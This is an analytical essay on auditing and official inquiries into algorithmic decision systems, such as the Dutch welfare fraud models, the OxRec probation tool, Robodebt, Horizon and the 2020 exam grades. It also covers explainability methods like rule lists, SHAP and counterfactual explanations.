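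Rotterdam's own evaluation found the model only 50% more accurate than random selection. Random checks found some breach of the rules in 21% of cases. If "50% more accurate" means that the model's selections turned up breaches 1.5 times as often as random checks, about 32 of every 100 people it selected had broken a rule and 68 had done nothing wrong. Some of the 32 had only made a mistake, since the outcome the model predicted did not distinguish mistakes from fraud.

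However, Lighthouse did not learn which people in the data had broken the rules. It could show that the model scored women higher, but not whether high-scoring women were more often innocent than high-scoring men. Changing one fact at a time can also create unlikely profiles, such as a 60-year-old with a toddler.

van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes (2025), in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, argue that the city could have found the biases before using the model by examining the list of inputs and the history of Dutch welfare policy. The list does include language and past partners, which should have prompted questions. But a list cannot show how much each item matters. Being single looks like an obvious source of bias against single mothers, and Lighthouse found that it had little effect on the score.

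The code also contained a test for whether the model selected some groups too often, but the city said it had not used the test. Rotterdam suspended the model in 2021 after other internal checks found bias that the city couldn't remove. Lighthouse published its findings two years later.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to avoid these mistakes. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes how the city began designing a model called Smart Check in 2019 to decide which new welfare applications needed investigation. Caseworkers were making that choice at the time, and more than half of the resulting investigations found nothing wrong. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger share of investigations and save €2.4 million a year.

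The city chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that lets people see how each feature affects a score. The model used 15 features, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte approved it, but the Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, did not. The council's criticism led the city to drop some features, but in March 2022 the council called for an end to the project. It argued that scoring everyone was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

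The city tested the first model on past applications, with investigators re-examining the ones it flagged. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives error rates that show how much depended on the choice of measure:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
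| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not need investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model appears biased against non-Dutch applicants in the first three rows and against Dutch applicants in the last. Amsterdam chose the second measure to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By that measure, the model also wrongly flagged people with non-Western nationalities almost twice as often as people with Western ones.

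The city then tested its caseworkers for bias as well. They had the opposite bias, wrongly flagging Dutch people and women more often.

To correct the model, the city reweighted its training data. Among past applications that had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to those from people with Western nationalities and less to those from people with non-Western ones, and it did the reverse among applications that had not deserved investigation. This weakened the link in the data between errors and features common among non-Western applicants. By the city's chosen measure, the gap almost disappeared. But the gap in the table's last row grew, and full-time parents, whom the first model already wrongly flagged more often, did worse than before.

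The retrained model also seemed about 20% more accurate than caseworkers. In mid-2023 the city tested it on nearly 1,600 new applications, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation. The model was supposed to flag fewer people than caseworkers had, but it flagged more and was no better at finding the applications that needed attention. Its bias had also reversed, and it now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones.

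The excess flags probably arose because the threshold suited the training data but was too low for actual applicants. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of applicants. The city could have fixed the problem by raising the threshold.

The reversal is harder to explain, and some of it may have been chance. Suppose the model wrongly flagged 110 women and 90 men from equally large groups, a gap of 22%. An unbiased model would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. The project's manager, Paul de Koning, wanted another 12 months of testing. But by his account the city could not "definitely" say that the model did not discriminate, and in November 2023 the official in charge, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the pilot. The project had cost roughly €535,000.

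The Pulitzer Center reports that caseworkers reviewed the same applications as the model during the pilot, but Lighthouse writes in its methodology that the model fully replaced them. If Lighthouse is right, the city could compare the model only with caseworkers' results from other periods, when the applicants may have been different.

### Did scrutiny succeed in Amsterdam?

Amsterdam's scrutiny of its model arguably worked. The city stated its aims in advance, measured the results on real cases, published the design and stopped after a few months when the model failed. Rotterdam, by contrast, used a weak model for about four years.

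Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, told the reporters that Amsterdam had used every tool recommended for responsible AI and had still continued with "something that is fundamentally a bad idea". He had warned that evening out errors across nationalities would not protect smaller groups, such as migrant women, and he doubted that a city has the right to judge people on such predictions at all. He suggested building an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied.

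The pilot supports the first reading more directly. One failure, partly due to a badly set threshold, doesn't show that no such model could work. But even a successful pilot would not have answered the ethical objections of de Zwart and the Participation Council. City councillors had little chance to debate those objections, since they learned of the project only in the month the pilot was due to start.

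Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that stopping it also meant choosing to return to caseworkers whom the city had found to be biased. Amsterdam promised a report on that bias but has postponed it several times. The case for abandoning the biased model would be stronger if the city had dealt with the caseworkers' bias.

Smart Check also shows that people can understand a model and still not foresee its errors. Everyone involved could see which features raised a score, but not that the errors would shift towards women and Dutch applicants. The city learned that only by testing the model on new cases. The public record is still out of date. The Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, last changed in September 2025, lists Smart Check as out of use but still describes it as better than staff at choosing which applications to investigate.

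### Bias audits and validity audits

Amsterdam tested both whether its model was biased and whether it worked. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) argues that companies often test only for bias. His main example is software that screens job applicants. Its makers advertise that it has passed bias audits, which New York City requires, but as far as he knows, none of them has let independent auditors check whether the scores predict job performance.

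The two kinds of audit can give opposite results. Suppose a program ignores every application and passes a random 20% of men and 20% of women. It would get a perfect result in an audit that compares selection rates, even though its scores would contain no information about the applicants.

Narayanan suspects that some real products are not much better. One type of test measures how long applicants wait before popping a virtual balloon, which has no obvious connection with most jobs. Journalists who tested Retorio, a program that assesses video interviews, found that the same video got a much higher score when they digitally added glasses to the applicant or a bookshelf to the background.

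Narayanan accepts that job interviews often work badly, but he thinks a cheap program that predicts no worse can still do harm. He argues that making applicants perform for a machine and guess what will score well demeans them, and that employers mostly impose this on people applying for low-paid work in shops and call centres. An open lottery would be just as cheap and would not require applicants to perform.

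He calls bias audits in such cases a bandage for a bandage, because they improve software that covers up a hiring process that doesn't work. He is less sure whether the audits make matters worse or merely fail to help. He credits public pressure over bias with some real changes, such as Amazon scrapping a CV-rating program that favoured men.

The hospital audits suggest that he is right to separate the two questions, but that comparing groups can also show that a score doesn't work as intended. Wong and colleagues found no major unexplained differences between racial groups in the new sepsis model, so a bias audit alone would not have shown that most of its alerts were false. Obermeyer and colleagues set out to study racial bias and, by comparing the health of Black and White patients with the same score, discovered that the score had the wrong target for everyone. They could have missed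 this if they had only compared how often the hospital selected patients from each group, because Black patients made up 12% of the sample and about 18% of those selected.

Even a score that passes both kinds of audit may be objectionable. Narayanan argues that if ProPublica had found no racial gap in COMPAS, courts would still have to decide whether they may detain people for crimes they haven't committed.

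### Systems that nobody opens

Auditors can examine only the systems they are given access to. Lighthouse contacted dozens of cities, and only Rotterdam handed over its model, code and data. France's social security agency told Lighthouse that it had never audited its model for bias. Amsterdam was confident at the time that it had built a fair system, and it disclosed its documents at once.

The published audits can't show what share of all scores are faulty, because the audited systems may not be typical. They would be better than average if agencies that are proud of their models are more willing to disclose them. But journalists and researchers also look for systems they already suspect, which would have the opposite effect, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

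Privacy law limits what even a willing agency can share with auditors. Amsterdam could not release applicants' records, so Lighthouse wrote the tests, and the city ran them and sent back totals for each group. Other agencies could copy this arrangement, but the auditor has to trust the results the agency sends. Lighthouse saw no sign of manipulation, though the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier figures.

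An audit also goes out of date when the model is retrained. Rotterdam retrained its model every year, so the journalists' results strictly apply only to the version it used in 2020 and 2021. A hospital that retrains its sepsis model has to validate it again, but Wong and colleagues cite evidence that health systems commonly adopt such tools without ever testing them on their own patients.

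## Official inquiries into automated systems that went unchecked

Auditors usually depend on an agency's cooperation, but official inquiries can often compel it to hand over documents and require its staff to give evidence. Inquiries can therefore establish who knew of a fault and what they did about it. Most begin only after a scandal. The 2025 inspection of Dutch probation was more routine, and it found that a score had never worked as its designers intended.

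### OxRec's three software faults

Dutch probation officers advise prosecutors and judges about people suspected or convicted of crimes, and their advice can affect a sentence or an early release. From 2018, whenever they gave such advice, they had to fill in OxRec, a tool that estimates a person's chance of reoffending within one or two years. Recently they did so about 44,000 times a year. OxRec bases its estimate on 13 facts about the person, such as age, drug misuse and income. For reoffending of any kind, a two-year risk below 30% counts as low, 30–50% as medium and above 50% as high. For violent reoffending, the limits are 10% and 30%.

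In *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2026), the Dutch Inspectorate of Justice and Security describes how its staff examined the program's code and compared it with the published formula. They found three faults, all present since 2018:

- The software applied the formula for prisoners to people who were not in prison, and the other way round. This raised the estimated risk for non-prisoners and lowered it for prisoners.
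- It classed prisoners who had served less than six months as non-prisoners. Because of the swap, these people got the prisoners' formula after all, so the mistake did them no further harm.
- It gave drug misuse a weight of 0.512 instead of 0.571 when predicting reoffending of any kind, so drug users' scores were too low.

The wrong drug weight did less damage than the swap. OxRec is a Cox model, in which the weights multiply a person's rate of reoffending. In the standard form of such a model, this error would turn a correct risk of 40% into about 38%. The swap also hid the second fault, so correcting only the swap would have made OxRec start using the wrong formula for short-term prisoners.

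### What the 21% figure means

To estimate the combined effect, the inspectors listed every possible combination of answers, more than 2.9 million in all. They calculated the risk for each combination twice, once as the designers intended and once as the probation service's software did.

| Risk category given by the service's software | Any reoffending | Violent reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| As intended | 78.8% | 94.2% |
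| Too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |

About 21% of the combinations therefore fell in the wrong category for reoffending of any kind, and about 6% for violent reoffending. The Inspectorate's press release, *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (2026), described this as an incorrect risk in "approximately a quarter of the recommendations". DutchNews.nl's *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026) reported that the system is wrong 20% of the time.

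The inspectors counted combinations of answers, not people, so neither version is right. A combination that described thousands of suspects counted the same as one that described nobody. The figure also measures how far the software departed from its design, not how often it was wrong about who would reoffend.

The simulation also covered more than software faults. The Dutch version leaves out severe mental illness and migration background, which the original used, and the inspectors counted the effect of both omissions as error. But the service left out migration background deliberately, to avoid treating people differently because of their ethnicity. And since the simulation includes every combination once, half of its imaginary people should have a severe mental illness.

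Seena Fazel, one of OxRec's developers, told NL Times that the Inspectorate had overstated the problem (*Probation algorithm may be discriminatory, often underestimates chance of reoffending*, 2026). He said that no more than 3% of people in comparable groups have such an illness, and that his team had simulated 100,000 people and found an average difference in predicted risk of only about 1%. He also pointed out that the original developers had no part in writing the faulty software.

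An average can hide large errors in opposite directions, however. In the Inspectorate's simulation, 75% of the combinations got too low a risk of reoffending, by 4.9 percentage points on average, and the rest got too high a risk, by 6.2 points. The average error was therefore about 5 points, or about 2 if overestimates are allowed to cancel underestimates. Fazel didn't specify in his statement which average he used.

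The probation service could find out how many people the swapped formulas put in the wrong category by running the correct formula on the OxRec data it has collected since 2018. Researchers in Allegheny did something similar when they worked out which families had received the wrong score. The recalculation could not measure the effect of severe mental illness, because the software gave officers nowhere to record it.

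### Swedish prisoners and Dutch suspects

Even with correct code, OxRec would have been a poor fit for Dutch probation. Its developers derived the weights from data on 37,100 people who were in Swedish prisons between 2001 and 2009. The Dutch service also applied it to people serving sentences outside prison and to suspects who had not been convicted.

The service asked for a validation before it adopted the tool. The developers tested OxRec on 15,401 Dutch people from 2011 and 2012 and found that it greatly overestimated their risk. They then lowered everyone's score by the same factor, so that the average prediction matched the average outcome. Fazel therefore rejects the claim that OxRec relies on old Swedish data. But the Inspectorate is right that the weights still come from Swedish data. Scaling down every score can't correct a model that gives too much weight to drugs and too little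 to age, and it leaves the ranking of people unchanged.

That ranking was poorer than in Sweden, with an AUC of 0.68 instead of 0.75. One likely reason is that the two countries defined 11 of the 13 facts differently. In Sweden, for example, having a job meant at least four hours of paid work a month, while Dutch officers also counted volunteering and looking after children.

The two omitted facts caused further errors. The software gave everyone 30.75% of the weight for a migration background, because that was the share of the Swedish prisoners who had one. It also scored everyone as having no severe mental illness. Such shortcuts can be reasonable for measuring how a model performs across a whole population, but they guarantee an error for each individual. The service should have retrained the model without those facts, but it never did.

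The Inspectorate also examined three scores for men accused or convicted of sexual offences and found no faults in their code. Two had never been validated in the Netherlands, and the third had been validated there only on data from 1995 to 2002. Officers saw a risk category from these tools but no percentage. "High" meant a risk of at least 19.6% on one of them but more than 50% for general reoffending on OxRec, and an officer could easily think it meant the same risk on both.

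### A public formula that nobody checked

OxRec's developers had published its formula and every weight in an open-access journal, so it was not opaque in the usual sense. The formula is simple enough to work out on a calculator, and each fact raises or lowers the risk. Probation reports stated that the officer had used OxRec and gave the resulting percentage. The inspectors found 97 published court judgments that referred to OxRec.

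Anyone with the article and access to the software could have worked out one case by hand and compared the result with the software's. The software departed from the intended calculation in every case, so a few such tests would probably have exposed the swap. But nobody at the three organisations that run Dutch probation was responsible for the algorithms. The organisations had too few software tests to catch the fault and no plan to validate the score again after introducing it.

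Probation officers could not easily have noticed the problem, because the software didn't show them the weights that produced a high score and they often never learn whether someone reoffends. Publishing a formula makes it possible to check a system, but someone still has to do the checking, and outsiders who had read the article could not have known that the service's program differed from the published formula.

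### The warning in 2020

In 2020 the law professor Gijs van Dijck warned that OxRec's use of a neighbourhood score could lead to ethnic profiling, even though nobody enters a person's ethnicity, because people with a migration background are concentrated in some areas.

The probation service replied that the Dutch version didn't ask about ethnicity. The minister replied that the neighbourhood score selected people by socio-economic status. Neither reply addresses the argument that neighbourhood can stand in for ethnicity without anyone intending it. The service also said that the neighbourhood score changed the predicted risk by only 0–2% on average. This reduces the possible harm but also weakens the case for using the score.

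The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights regards neighbourhood and income as likely stand-ins for race or nationality. It accepts their use only under strict conditions, including proof that they substantially improve the predictions and that no reasonable alternative exists. The Inspectorate found that the service had never compared OxRec with a version that left out neighbourhood and income, and that it had taken no steps since 2020 to prevent or measure discrimination.

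In March 2026, the state secretary for justice defended such factors in the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Coenradie (JA21) aan de Staatssecretaris* (2026), a set of parliamentary questions and answers. She agreed that they are statistically related to reoffending and that ignoring them could make the estimates less realistic. The service would remove them only if it found that they led to unjustified distinctions. Her position is defensible, but it depends on a test the service could have run in 2020. The inspectors did not test for this either, so nobody yet knows whether OxRec put people with a migration background at a disadvantage.

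### A coin toss as the alternative

Officially, OxRec supported officers' judgement and did not replace it, and officers could depart from its result if they gave reasons. But a training podcast told them that their own judgement was as reliable as tossing a coin. It also suggested that officers who thought a risk was medium when OxRec rated it low could check whether the percentage was within a point or two of medium, and adjust their judgement accordingly.

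The podcast exaggerated a real finding. Formulas have usually predicted at least as well as experts since Meehl's first comparisons, but this doesn't mean experts do no better than chance. In those comparisons, people had also applied the formulas correctly.

Officers' final judgement matched OxRec in 78% of cases in 2023 and 2024. This alone is weak evidence of automation bias, because officers and OxRec both use a person's criminal record and would often agree anyway. Other evidence makes it more likely that the score influenced officers. They had to give their final judgement immediately after seeing it, and some of the five officers the inspectors interviewed said that it counted as much as their own assessment or could settle a doubtful case. A study by the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam found that the score and the person's criminal record had the most influence on the final judgement,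 but did not find the score decisive.

### The ministry's defence and the pause

The Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026), a letter to parliament, compares the probation algorithm OxRec to a "mirror" in which probation officers check a judgement they have already reached. The ministry credits the tool with making advice more efficient and consistent. It regrets the errors but argues that nobody can establish whether they changed any advice, let alone a sentence, because nobody can reconstruct an officer's judgement afterwards.

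This is probably true of individual cases. But it means the ministry relies on human judgement both to catch wrong scores and to explain why nobody can trace the harm, much as Green predicted of policies that depend on human oversight. When a member of parliament asked whether anyone had demonstrably received a heavier punishment because of an algorithm, the state secretary answered no. The Inspectorate had not studied the effects on advice or sentences, so that answer is not evidence that it never happened. The probation service's director, Jessica Westerik, told a television programme that she couldn't rule out early releases or longer sentences but thought them very unlikely, according to DutchNews.nl.

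The Inspectorate warned the service and the ministry in mid-2025. The service corrected the swapped formulas that autumn, although the ministry's letter does not mention whether it also changed the six-month rule. The service stopped using OxRec on 12 February 2026, the day the findings became public. In the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS) aan de Staatssecretaris* (2026), the state secretary said that pausing earlier would have been irresponsible because many officers needed new working arrangements. Under the replacement described in the letter, officers would make the same structured assessment as before, and a colleague would check it.

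The ministry wants to bring OxRec back once the service has made all the improvements, including a full check of the software. It promised parliament an update in autumn 2026. In March 2026 the tool was still out of use, and the government had given no date for its return.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Inspectorate began supervising algorithms partly because of an earlier Dutch scandal. For years, the tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as childcare benefit fraudsters and demanded that they repay their benefits.

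From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a predictive model to rate applications by their risk of being incorrect. For some years, one of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Officials manually reviewed the highest-risk applications, but according to a 2021 Amnesty International investigation, the system gave them no reason for a high score. The Dutch data protection authority found the use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory, and fined the tax authority €2.75 million in 2021.

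The score does not account for most of the harm, though. Many parents came under suspicion because officials were investigating their childcare agency. Whatever had prompted the check, parents had to prove they had paid all their childcare costs. A parent with €10,000 of costs who could document only €9,500 might have to repay the whole year's benefit. The highest administrative court upheld this all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. Even a perfectly accurate model would have sent parents with small errors into the same procedure.

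In 2017 the national ombudsman criticised the treatment of about 230 families in one investigation and called for compensation. The same year Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the benefits office, advised her superiors that the office had acted wrongly and should compensate the families. Her superiors did not follow her advice, and her memo became public only in 2020. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee concluded that ministers, parliament and the courts had all violated basic principles of the rule of law. The cabinet resigned a month later.

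Parents had lost savings, jobs and homes by then. The government cancelled debts and promised at least €30,000 to each recognised victim. It had recognised around 40,000 parents by 2025, but many have waited years for an assessment of their full losses. A second parliamentary inquiry warned in 2024 that similar injustices could happen again.

The benefits office now uses an algorithm to find parents who may need help to avoid a large repayment. Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026) reports that more than 1,800 parents had accepted such help by June 2024, most of them found through the algorithm. But in May 2025 the Netherlands Court of Audit warned that staff looking for benefit abuse could read the notes from conversations with these parents. The office was still using the algorithm in December 2026 and had not entered it in the public algorithm register.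 Even if the algorithm correctly identifies parents who need help, they may have good reason to refuse it if accepting could expose them to another fraud investigation.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme calculated alleged debts, and the British Post Office's Horizon system kept accounts. Neither made predictions, so they are evidence of how institutions treat automated output in general, not of how well scores forecast behaviour.

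Robodebt, which ran from 2015 to 2019, compared the income people had reported to the welfare agency with their annual income in tax records. Benefits depended on what someone earned each fortnight, but the tax records often didn't show when they had earned the money. If a person didn't supply the missing details, the system divided the annual total by 26 and treated the result as their income for every fortnight.

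Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost their job and correctly reported no income while on benefits. The system would average their annual income of A$26,000 to A$1,000 a fortnight and treat them as having concealed that amount each time they claimed. The arithmetic was correct, but an annual average cannot establish what someone earned in a particular fortnight.

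People had to disprove the debt with payslips or bank records that could be several years old. Staff had often asked employers for this information before, and the scheme saved money by shifting that work to the people accused of owing the debt.

Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging income in this way would be unlawful without new legislation. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled against several of the debts. The government didn't appeal, so no higher court considered the question and the scheme continued. The government did not concede that a debt was unlawful until November 2019, in a case Deanna Amato had brought in the Federal Court.

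A judge later found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million of it. A royal commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal" in its 2023 report. Its witnesses included two mothers whose sons had killed themselves after receiving debt notices. By then the government had refunded the money and paid A$112 million under a class-action settlement. In September 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million, subject to court approval.

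### Horizon

In 1999, the Post Office introduced Horizon, an accounting system from the company that became Fujitsu's British arm. When Horizon showed a cash shortfall at a branch, the Post Office required the subpostmaster, the self-employed person who ran the branch, to make up the difference. Courts convicted more than 900 people of offences such as theft and false accounting on the basis of Horizon's figures. One of those convicted, Seema Misra, was pregnant when she was sent to prison in 2010.

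English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not. Although the prosecution formally still had to prove guilt, in practice a subpostmaster had to find a specific reason to doubt Horizon, while the Post Office and Fujitsu held the technical records. Helpline staff told many callers that nobody else was having problems.

The subpostmaster Alan Bates questioned the system from 2000, and the magazine Computer Weekly published several similar stories in 2009. In 2013 the barrister Simon Clarke advised the Post Office that a Fujitsu engineer who had given expert evidence at trials had failed to disclose known bugs. The Post Office did not tell most of the people it had prosecuted about this. Fujitsu staff could also alter branch accounts remotely, but the Post Office denied this for years.

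In 2019, after Bates and more than 500 others sued, the High Court found that the original Horizon system was "not remotely robust". Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions by law in 2024. The first volume of the public inquiry's report, published in July 2025, found a real possibility that at least 13 people had killed themselves as a result of the scandal. It also found that some Post Office employees knew, or should have known, that the original system could make errors. By then the government had paid more than £1 billion in compensation, including offers of £600,000 to people whose convictions had been quashed, but some claims were still unresolved.

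### The exam grades of 2020

England's exam-grading algorithm lasted only a few days. When exams were cancelled in 2020 because of the pandemic, the regulator Ofqual asked teachers to predict each pupil's grade and to rank the pupils in each subject. For most classes, the algorithm used the ranking but not the predicted grades. It calculated how many pupils at a school should get each grade, mainly from the school's results in previous years, and assigned those grades to pupils in rank order.

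A strong pupil at a school where nobody had recently got an A* could therefore have almost no chance of getting one. For very small classes, which were more common in private schools, Ofqual used the teachers' predictions. About 39% of the A-level grades issued on 13 August were lower than teachers had predicted. After protests, the government replaced the algorithm's grades with the teachers' predictions on 17 August, except where the algorithm's grade was higher.

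Hundreds of thousands of pupils had received their results on the same morning. They could compare their results with their teachers' expectations and with each other's, and universities were about to act on those results. Pupils could also complain without disclosing a suspected crime or a debt. But someone accused of benefit fraud or theft has good reason to keep quiet and no easy way to find others in the same position.

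The protest succeeded quickly, but it did not show that teachers' predictions were more accurate. The share of A-level grades at A or A* rose from about 25% in 2019 to about 38%. Teachers had probably been too generous on average, which Ofqual had been trying to prevent. People were persuaded by the objection that a pupil's grade should not depend so heavily on how earlier pupils at the same school had done.

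### How institutions dismissed the doubts

In the benefits scandal, Robodebt and Horizon, lawyers gave serious written warnings years before the institutions admitted the problems. They needed no special insight into software to do so. Palmen objected to how the office had treated parents, the Australian lawyers objected to a calculation without a legal basis, and Clarke objected that an expert had withheld evidence. To act on these warnings, their superiors would have had to admit that earlier decisions were wrong, which would have been expensive and embarrassing. Someone outside the organisation would have had less reason to suppress the warnings.

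Institutions could also treat each successful complaint as an exception. A welfare agency that loses an appeal can cancel that debt and keep using the method that produced it. The system still appears accurate because most people pay or give up. A low number of successful challenges is therefore poor evidence of accuracy unless people could realistically challenge the decisions.

Many people affected by the other systems knew that something was wrong, even if nobody believed them. But a suspect whose reoffending risk OxRec puts at 34% when it should be 39% has no way to notice the error, and someone whose risk is underestimated has no reason to complain. Better appeals would have done little to reveal the swapped formulas, which only a check of the software was likely to find.

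### Why failures give no rate

Inquiries can trace how a failure happened in more detail than almost any other kind of evidence, but they select cases because something went wrong. They therefore can't show how common such failures are, or whether ignored warnings predict them. Suppose 20 of 1,000 systems failed disastrously, and staff had warned about all 20. If staff had also given similar warnings about 200 systems that worked, only one warning in eleven would have preceded a disaster, but inquiries would examine only the 20 failures.

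The warnings would still have some value. Working out a few OxRec cases by hand would have taken very little effort, so it would have been worth doing even if such checks usually find nothing. Suspending a whole system after every warning would be harder to justify.

Inquiries also rarely establish what would have happened without the system. Probation officers made mistakes before OxRec, and the inspectors did not compare the officers' advice with and without it. The CPB, the Dutch government's economic research bureau, argues that agencies can reliably measure the effects of such systems with econometric methods. According to Gemeente.nu's *CPB* (2026), the bureau advises agencies to evaluate the whole process of prediction, human decision and intervention, because good predictions don't automatically lead to better results.

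To find out how often systems fail, inspectors would have to choose some at random, including ones nobody has complained about. The Inspectorate chose probation for its first investigation of algorithms partly because of earlier concerns about OxRec. Those concerns were about discrimination, and nobody had suspected that the formulas were swapped.

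## Whether explanations help people judge a score

Probation officers who used OxRec could not see how it produced its percentages. Showing people why a system gave a particular score might help them trust sound scores and question faulty ones. People tend to find such explanations convincing, but in experiments the explanations have improved decisions only under fairly narrow conditions.

### Models simple enough to read

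A model that people can read needs no separate explanation. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives one that predicts whether someone in Broward County will be arrested within two years. This is the whole model:

1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three previous offences, predict an arrest.
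3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three previous offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

An algorithm called CORELS found these rules in the county's records. It looks for the list that minimises

share of past cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

where λ is the accuracy that someone would give up to make the list one rule shorter. If λ is 0.01, CORELS adds a rule only when the rule cuts the error rate by at least one percentage point.

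A 19-year-old man with no criminal record can see that the model predicts his arrest purely because of his age and sex, and he can argue that it shouldn't. But he can't see how often the first rule is right. A points system gives more detail. In another of Rudin's examples, which predicts arrest within three years of release, people get one point for having at least two previous arrests and another for being aged 18 to 24. One point means a 50% risk and two points a 73% risk. A 22-year-old with two previous arrests would therefore usually have a risk of 73%, compared with 50% for a 30-year-old with the same record. (Three other items can add or subtract a point.)

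### Dividing a score among its features

Nobody can read a model like Rotterdam's, with its hundreds of decision trees. For such models, developers often use feature attribution, which credits each feature with part of the score. The popular SHAP method relies on a formula that the economist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing a group's winnings among its members:

φᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)]

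Here φᵢ is the credit for feature *i*, *n* is the number of features and *v*(*S*) is the prediction when only the features in the set *S* are known. The sum covers every set *S* that leaves out *i*. The formula gives the average change in the prediction when *i* is revealed, taken over every possible order of revealing the features one at a time.

Suppose that a loan applicant has large debts and has just lost a job:

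| Known features | Predicted risk of default |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 |
| Debt only | 0.30 |
| Job loss only | 0.20 |
| Both | 0.60 |

Two features can be added in two orders. If debt comes first, it adds 0.20 and job loss then adds 0.30. If job loss comes first, it adds 0.10 and debt then adds 0.40. Each feature's credit is the average of what it adds, which is (0.20 + 0.40)/2 = 0.30 for debt and (0.30 + 0.10)/2 = 0.20 for job loss. The two credits add up to the full rise from 0.10 to 0.60.

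These credits don't show how the model combines the two facts. Debt alone would add 0.20 to the risk, and job loss alone would add 0.10. The remaining 0.20 comes from having both problems at once, and the formula splits it equally between them. If the risk were 0.40 with debt only and 0.30 with job loss only, the credits would be the same, but the combination would add no extra risk. A loan officer who sees only the credits can't tell these two models apart.

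The applicant can't learn from the credits whether debt causes default. Illness might lead some people both to borrow and to miss payments, and debt would then help predict default without causing it. The credits also don't show whether a lender should count a job loss that the applicant couldn't prevent, or whether the debt on file is really theirs. A credit of 0.30 for debt doesn't mean that paying it off would lower the risk by 0.30, because leaving someone's debt out of the model's input is different from entering it as zero.

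For text and images, a program can highlight the words or areas that most affected the result. In an example from Rudin, the highlights on an animal photograph look almost the same whether they are meant to support the label "Siberian husky" or "transverse flute". A viewer learns which part of the picture mattered, but not how the network used it.

### What would have changed the result

A program finds a counterfactual explanation, such as "With £2,000 more in income, you would have got the loan", by altering the applicant's data and searching for the smallest change that produces a different result. The program needs no access to the model's inner workings.

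Usually many such statements are true at once. Suppose that a lender approves anyone whose income minus twice their debt is at least £12,000. An applicant with an income of £28,000 and a debt of £9,000 falls £2,000 short. They would be approved with £2,000 more income, with £1,000 less debt, or with £1,000 more income and £500 less debt. Which of these changes is smallest depends on how the programmer compares income with debt.

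A lender could therefore choose the explanation that suits it best, a practice for which Huang and Grote cite the term "explanation hacking". They also point out that an applicant who wants to reapply needs to know about things they can change, while one who suspects discrimination needs to know about things they can't, such as race or age. Finding discrimination may take many tests. A model might still reject a Black woman if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept her if both were. Five such features would give 31 combinations to test, even if each had only one alternative.

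Counterfactuals can also be poor advice because the usual methods treat features as independent. But a person who earns more may also save more, so a smaller rise in income than the one suggested might have been enough.

Using a counterfactual to challenge a decision often takes specialist knowledge. In an example from Huang and Grote, a hospital's model rates a vegan named Yaojun as being at high risk of chronic fatigue, and he learns that it would not do so if he ate meat. The pattern is reasonable in general, since vegan diets can lead to iron deficiency. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder in which patients tend to have too much iron, so the pattern probably does not apply to him. He can argue this only because he knows about his illness and how iron affects fatigue.

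Huang and Grote would therefore give people case workers to help them choose which changes to test. The number of tests would need a limit, because someone who ran enough of them could reconstruct the model or infer private information. For errors in the data, they recommend the much simpler step of asking applicants to confirm their records.

### Rudin's case for readable models

Rudin argues on practical grounds that institutions should stop using opaque models for high-stakes decisions when a readable one would do as well. A readable model needs no added explanation, and an explanation that a second program adds to an opaque model can misdescribe it.

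A readable model also makes it easier to consider facts outside the database. According to Rudin, COMPAS does not include the seriousness of the current offence, and many judges may not know this. A judge who could see the rules would know to consider the seriousness of the offence separately.

Simple models also leave less room for clerical mistakes. Rudin notes that COMPAS requires more than 130 entries. If clerks got 1% of entries wrong, about 73% of questionnaires that long would contain at least one mistake, compared with about 10% of questionnaires with ten entries. The 73% figure exaggerates the danger if most of the entries do not affect the risk score, as the maker of COMPAS maintains.

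Rudin calls the general trade-off between readability and accuracy a myth, at least for data made up of meaningful facts such as age and criminal record. In Broward County, the rule list above had error rates similar to those of COMPAS. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid, the performance of different algorithms on the same data varied by at most 1%. The team made larger gains by reading the results and correcting the mistakes they found in the data, and its most accurate models were simple ones.

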